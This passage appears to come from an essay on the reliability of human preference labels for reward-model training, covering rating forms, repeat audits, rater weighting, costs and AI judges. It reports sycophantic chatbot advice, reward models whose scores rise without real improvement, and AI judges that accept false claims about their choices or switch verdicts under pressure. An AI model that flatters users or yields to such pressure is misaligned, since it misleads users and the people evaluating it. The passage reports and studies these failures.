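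Maya's capacity depends on what she is judging. She understands the reply and can say whether it was clear or comforting. But it is eleven at night and Dana has just canceled again, so Maya may be too upset to consider that the chatbot has heard only one side, or to weigh ten years of friendship against one bad month. If so, her thumbs-up is better evidence about the reply's tone than about its advice.

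Maya also lacks information. Dana's father is in the hospital, and Dana hasn't told anyone. Neither Maya nor the chatbot could have known this, but the chatbot could have said there might be an explanation and suggested that Maya ask Dana. Maya also may not realize that a sycophantic chatbot would probably have taken Dana's side if Dana had consulted it instead. The company could tell Maya this without knowing anything about Dana.

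Finally, Maya may not have had a preference about ending the friendship. She may have been considering it for a year, in which case the reply helped her express a settled wish, or she may have been hurt and asked because she wanted sympathy. If she had asked how to save the friendship, the chatbot might have drafted a warm invitation, and she might have approved of that too. Because she saw only one reply, her thumbs-up can't show which she would have chosen.

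Now suppose that 10% of users who would still endorse such advice a month later give it a thumbs-up at the time, and so do 8% of those who would regret it. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so a thumbs-up raises the probability of lasting endorsement from 50% to only 56%. The click is therefore almost no evidence that the advice was right for her, even though it was strong evidence that she liked the reply.

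If Maya returns and says she wishes she hadn't sent the message, the company learns something that her thumbs-up didn't show. If she says she is glad she sent it, that is better evidence than her first reaction, like other judgments made in hindsight, though she may still not know about the hospital.

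## Building the conditions into data collection and checking them afterward

A company can't find out afterward why Maya pressed thumbs-up, but it can collect judgments in ways that help the four conditions hold and record enough to check later whether they did. The table shows how a developer could do this with paid raters.

| Condition | When collecting | What to record | What to test later | What the test can't show |
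|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Pay the same whichever answer raters pick, and let them skip without penalty | Pay rules, rejected work, skips, and why raters lost access | Stop scoring a random half of raters against the employer's answers, and see whether their choices change | Pressure that both halves still feel |
| Capacity | Match tasks to raters' knowledge, and keep sessions short | Expertise, time spent, and how long the rater had been working | Ask a sample of raters how the two answers differ | Whether a rater used what she understood when she chose |
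| Adequate information | Show the facts that matter beside the answers | Everything on the screen | Reveal a fact to a random half of raters and ask again | The effect of facts the developer doesn't know |
| A preference to report | Randomize the order, and offer "no preference" | Order, wording, ties and confidence | Repeat some comparisons in the same order, in the swapped order and in new words | A habit that affects every version of the question |

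### Letting raters say they have no preference

A rating form needs separate options for "no preference" and "I can't judge." "No preference" means that the rater finds the answers about equally good, which is evidence that their rewards should be close. "I can't judge" is not evidence about the answers, but it is a reason for the developer to send the task to someone else. If one "skip" button covers both, the developer can't tell which the rater meant.

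Raters use a tie option when they have one. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, people picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they thought both answers contained made-up information, and chose a tie in the other 47%. A form without a tie option would have produced a winner in those too.

Raters may choose "no preference" because it is the quickest way to finish a task. A developer can check for this by including some pairs of identical answers, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did, and some pairs with one obviously broken answer. An attentive rater should call the identical pairs ties but not the others.

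### Confidence and response times

Asking raters how sure they are helps to separate strong preferences from weak ones, but the format of the question matters. In an experiment with AI-generated images, *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) asked people for the probability that they preferred X to Y and the probability that they preferred Y to X, which should add up to 100%. The researchers dropped anyone whose figures added up to more than 110%, along with people who weren't native English speakers or who broke the rules, leaving only 29 of 60 people. The remaining raters' preferences looked stronger, but some of those dropped may have had clear preferences and a poor grasp of percentages. Options such as "slightly better" and "much better" would probably exclude fewer raters.

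Response times cost nothing to record. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model of this, in which a rater's leaning drifts at random around a trend until it reaches a threshold for one answer. A larger reward gap makes the trend stronger. The model gives the same choice rates as the Bradley-Terry formula, and an average decision time of

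(2p - 1)/(2g)

in arbitrary units, where g is the reward gap and p is how often the rater picks the answer she favors. As the gap shrinks to nothing, the time approaches 0.25. A rater who picks A 75% of the time takes 9% less time than that, and one who picks it 99% of the time takes 57% less.

Response times could help show whether a 75% choice rate for A comes from raters who all mildly prefer A, or from a divided group in which half firmly prefer A and half have no preference. If the firm half pick A 99% of the time, the average decision in the divided group is about 22% faster than in the group who all mildly prefer A, and the divided group's times fall into a fast cluster and a slow one.

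Reading two long answers takes much longer than deciding between them, and a rater who doesn't read at all is fastest. Response times also don't reveal some serious problems. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices, those who didn't object took about as long to explain an answer they hadn't chosen as one they had. Response times are most useful for finding raters who answered faster than anyone could read.

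### Different readings of "helpful"

Repeat tests won't detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative." Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences in interpretation with differential item functioning, a method test designers use to find exam questions that work differently for different groups. The developer picks two groups of raters who call about the same share of answers helpful overall, then compares their ratings of each answer. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other call a warm but vague answer helpful, and the gap reverses for dry, factual answers, the groups are probably applying different standards.

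Two groups of raters may disagree about which answers are helpful because they understand the word "helpful" differently, or because they agree on its meaning but value different things. To help tell these apart, the developer can give a random half of each group a definition, such as "Helpful means that the answer solves the user's problem." If the gap between the groups is 30 points without the definition and five with it, most of the disagreement was about the word. If it is still 30 with the definition, the groups disagree about which answers solve the problem, and the developer should keep both views. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they read the criteria.

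Even a small rewording can change the question's meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?", because an answer can be accurate but incomplete.

### An audit of 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer picks 1,000 comparisons at random and gives each one back to its original rater a few weeks later, 500 in the original order and 500 with the order swapped. Raters choose the same answer again in 80% of the comparisons in the original order and 70% of the swapped ones.

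To interpret these figures, the developer can assume that every judgment is one of three kinds.

| Kind of judgment | Share | Same answer when the order stays the same | Same answer when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable: the rater always picks the same answer | s | 100% | 100% |
| Position-driven: she always picks the same side | p | 100% | 0% |
| Coin flip | c | 50% | 50% |

This gives three equations:

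s + p + c = 1

s + p + c/2 = 0.8

s + c/2 = 0.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c/2 = 0.2, so 40% of the judgments are coin flips. Subtracting the third from the second gives p = 0.1, so 10% are driven by position. The remaining 50% are stable. The audit compares each rater with herself, so unlike a comparison of two groups, it works even if some raters favor the left position and others the right.

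With 500 comparisons in each half, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for the coin flips and five for the other two shares. The position-driven share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Narrowing its margin to two points would take about 3,550 comparisons in each half. These margins are correct only if the comparisons are independent. If a few raters supplied most of the comparisons, the true margins are wider.

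The 40% is also a maximum because, as in Converse's survey, weak preferences can look like coin flips. The same 80% agreement would appear if every rater picked their favored answer 89% of the time. Memory has the opposite effect, because a rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it makes a coin flip look stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats and, if possible, showing the repeat in a separate session.

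Real raters can do better than this. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order of the answers swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

### Raters who pass the audit for the wrong reasons

The audit tests only whether a judgment is stable. Suppose that of the 50 stable judgments in every 100, ten come from raters who think "helpful" means "long", ten from raters who pick whatever they think the employer wants, and ten from raters who don't know that their favorite answer contains a made-up fact. All 30 stay the same when the developer repeats or swaps the question, so agreement is still 80% and 70%, but only 20 of the 100 judgments are stable for a reason the developer would accept.

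Each of these problems needs its own test. Giving a definition to a random half of the raters would reveal the first, and changing the pay rules would reveal the second. To test for the third, the developer has to find the made-up fact, tell the raters about it and ask them again.

Checking for flattery requires another comparison, since people may be more inclined to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts. A developer could give the same pairs of answers to people who didn't write the prompts. If the prompt writers choose the agreeable answer 70% of the time and the others choose it 50% of the time, the prompt writers' own opinions are probably affecting their labels.

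### Why accuracy misses bad labels

Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested whether accuracy reveals bad labels. He randomly flipped some of the labels in about 160,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, then trained reward models with 86 million and two billion parameters on the data.

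The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy fell only slightly. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. But even with 10% flipped, the answer it scored higher changed in 11% of the test pairs.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the gap falls so much faster than accuracy. If 90% of raters pick A and a fifth of labels are flipped at random, the labels favor A 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still has the higher reward, so the pair still counts as correct when measuring accuracy. But when the developer trains a language model with τ = 0.5, the odds of it writing A rather than B rise eightfold instead of 81-fold.

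The audit's raters would produce a similar loss. If the developer randomized the order of the answers, position-driven judgments would favor A and B equally often, as coin flips do. Half of the labels would then be unrelated to a lasting preference, which affects choice rates as much as flipping a quarter of them. That proportion falls between the two levels at which Wu's reward gaps halved.

A developer can make up for smaller reward gaps by weakening the penalty in training, provided all the gaps shrink together. Errors that concentrate on close pairs are harder to repair. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model changed its verdict on 40% of test pairs. When he flipped the 30% with the largest gaps, it changed its verdict on 23%. Raters are probably least reliable on close pairs, so random flipping may understate the damage from real mistakes.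 But a wrong label matters less to users when the two answers are almost equally good.

Wu also tested whether the damage affects the answers people would see. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 answers, selected the one a damaged reward model scored highest, and scored it again with the undamaged model. With half the labels flipped, the selected answers were no better than random choices. The damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the answers were improving. Those scores also tended to correlate with answer length.

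Both models were far smaller than those that leading companies use, and the larger one tolerated more errors. But Wu left the test labels unchanged, which made errors easier to detect than they usually are. A developer's test labels normally come from the same raters as its training labels. If 90% of those raters pick the flattering answer, a reward model that always favors flattery will match 90% of the test labels.

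### Excluding inconsistent raters

The simplest response to unstable labels is to drop the raters who gave them. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the same 150 prompts, and report that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped.

The filter itself probably had a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from each of three pools (everyone, the more consistent half, and the less consistent half) and compared their majority verdicts. Using only the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, or 11%, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% appears to combine both sets of flips. The 13.2-point shift in average scores is the difference between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

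A change in 11% of verdicts would still matter, but the prompts weren't typical. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose many borderline prompts for *PluriHarms*, and a small change in who votes can easily flip the verdicts on those.

The inconsistent raters were more permissive, giving lower harm scores, but they weren't necessarily careless. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They didn't use repeated prompts. Each theme can include both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who gives 10 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 90 to a request for methods will look less consistent than one who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. The first rater may be reading more carefully, but the filter would remove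 her before the other. Her average would also be lower, which may partly explain why inconsistent raters looked permissive.

A filter can therefore remove a point of view along with the noise. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predict inconsistency. So a developer could confirm that the remaining raters had the same mix of ages, sexes and politics as before, and still have lost many of the raters with permissive views. It is safer to compare the verdicts with and without the filter and examine the ones that change.

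### Giving some labels less weight

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering inconsistent raters improves the trained model. The closest newer test is *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Its method estimates which answer in each pair is truly preferred, scores raters by how often they match these estimates, revises the estimates to favor the better-scoring raters, and repeats until both stabilize. Training gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If five raters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3-2 vote gets 0.51.

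Huang and colleagues also tried removing the labels that raters were least confident about. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each figure is the trained model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model, as judged by an AI.

| Training labels | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
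| Least confident labels removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighted by reliability | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Removing unsure labels helped on two measures and hurt on one. Weighting helped on all three, though with another base model it lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. Much of the benefit seems to come from recognizing ties. A simple vote treated 12% of pairs in this dataset as ties, while the new method treated 29% as ties and left them out.

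These results are encouraging, but an AI judged the answers, so they don't show that the new models served people better. The method also doesn't settle the question about inconsistent raters, because it measures whether a rater agrees with others rather than with herself.

This method can reduce the influence of a consistent minority. Suppose three of five raters like blunt answers and two like gentle ones. The method tends to treat the blunt answers as truly preferred and the two dissenters as unreliable. If the dissenters' reliability falls to 0.5 while the others are at 0.8, the 60% majority gets 71% of the weight (2.4/3.4). This is reasonable when raters are checking a fact, but it is a serious flaw when they are supposed to represent a population, where, as Coyne argues, nobody should expect them to agree.

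*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of how people want household robots and similar machines to behave, avoids this problem by weighting people according to how often they give the same answers when they see the same 20 scenarios again, so someone with a rare but settled view keeps her full weight.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that comparing a rater's repeated answers with each other can also reveal more about how carefully she worked than comparing her answers with an expert's. Suppose 80% of careful raters and 80% of experts prefer A over B. A careful rater then matches a randomly chosen expert only 68% of the time, so a mismatch is weak evidence of carelessness. If her preference is settled, she should give the same answer nearly every time she repeats the comparison.

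But 20 repeats are too few to judge a person. Suppose a developer drops everyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 answers.

| The rater | True rate of repeating an answer | Chance that the developer drops her |
|---|---|---|
| Usually has a clear preference | 80% | 9% |
| Has weak preferences, and follows them 75% of the time | 62.5% | 67% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 94% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% |

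The rule catches most raters who answer at random, but it also excludes two thirds of the raters whose weak preferences would be good evidence when combined. Giving inconsistent raters less weight instead of excluding them would keep some of that evidence. Neither approach catches a rater who always picks the longer answer, and weighting by consistency would give her labels the most influence.

### Asking again and fixing the question

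The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Extra labels and lower weights work well against random errors, but not against a bias that every rater shares. If the wording or the pay rule has biased all the raters, the developer has to change it and collect new labels.

Repeat judgments are most useful on close pairs, where errors are probably common and Wu found them most damaging. A developer can spend its budget there and accept one label for pairs with an obvious winner. If the extra judgments remain evenly split, the developer should record a tie or a division of opinion instead of collecting more judgments until one side wins.

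Some developers use reward models to correct labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined two reward models to decide which human labels to keep and which to flip. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. This is good evidence that reward models can find mistakes that people recognize on a second look. This check doesn't help with a bias that the checkers share.

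Splitting a vague question into parts can prevent some bad labels. *DMoERM* (2024) divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. Three raters judged one group directly. For the other, they first scored five qualities, including readability and logic, and then gave an overall verdict. They agreed with each other more often on the overall verdict when they had scored the qualities first.

However, increasing agreement among raters can reduce validity. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programs by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting raters to agree, and *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have grouped them together. Kraus and Kroll advise developers to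 run a small pilot before writing stricter rules, to find out whether disagreements come from mistakes, unclear instructions or real differences of judgment.

### What the checks cost

Ghafouri and colleagues describe three levels of checking. Their percentages work out as follows for a $500,000 contract, which Lambert gives as an example of a small one.

| Level | What the developer adds | Extra cost | On a $500,000 contract |
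|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Repeats of 5-8% of each rater's items | 5-10% | $25,000-$50,000 |
| Targeted | Reworded versions of 10-15% of items | 15-25% | $75,000-$125,000 |
| Research | Repeats of 20-30% of items after one or two weeks, comparisons between groups, and interviews | 50% or more | $250,000 or more |

The 1,000-comparison audit would cost $500 at 50 cents a judgment, or $30,000 if each judgment takes a specialist 12 minutes at $150 an hour. Even the higher price may be worth paying if the developer audits the first batch, because finding a confusing question in the first week saves paying for five more weeks of answers to it.

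Outsiders can rarely run these checks. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Ghafouri and colleagues write that the most widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge an answer twice. Developers who don't want to release their labels could still publish how often raters repeated their judgments, with and without a change in the order of the answers.

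### Whether AI judges avoid these problems

An AI judge can favor an answer because of its position, even though it doesn't depend on wages or get tired at the end of a shift. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four AI judges 1,200 pairs each and made them choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. In *PARIKSHA*, over 90% of the judge's verdicts stayed the same, so the problem depends on the model and the task. A developer can reduce it at very little cost by asking in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict.

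AI judges may also pick a winner too often. When people thought both answers in *PARIKSHA* contained made-up information, the AI judge still picked one as better 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

In Wu's test, people failed to notice that he had swapped their choices. He gave a version of the test to fifteen models. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. He then calmly told it that it had picked the other answer and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

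Some of the better models seem to have relied on the explanation they had just written. When Wu had the models give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, and three other models also did significantly worse. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

The models were much easier to sway with an opinion. When Wu described their choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and they should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Developers don't normally argue with an AI judge, so 91% isn't the error rate of its labels, but the result does suggest a risk when the answers themselves contain claims about how good they are. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now well behind the best available, so current judges may do better.

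Comparing an AI judge's choices with people's preferences is a better test than repeating a question, because a developer can set a model to give nearly the same output every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where users compared answers to their own questions, an AI judge that could see their personal details predicted their choice only 59.6% of the time. It also favored personalized answers much more often than the users did.

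A developer has to compare a judge with human labels to find out whether it tracks people's preferences, so the quality of those labels still matters. If the labels had the same shares as in the 1,000-comparison audit and the order was randomized, a judge that correctly predicted every stable preference would match only 75% of them (0.5 + 0.5/2). A judge that also reproduced the raters' position habits would match 80%, and a developer who hadn't run the audit would choose it as the better judge.
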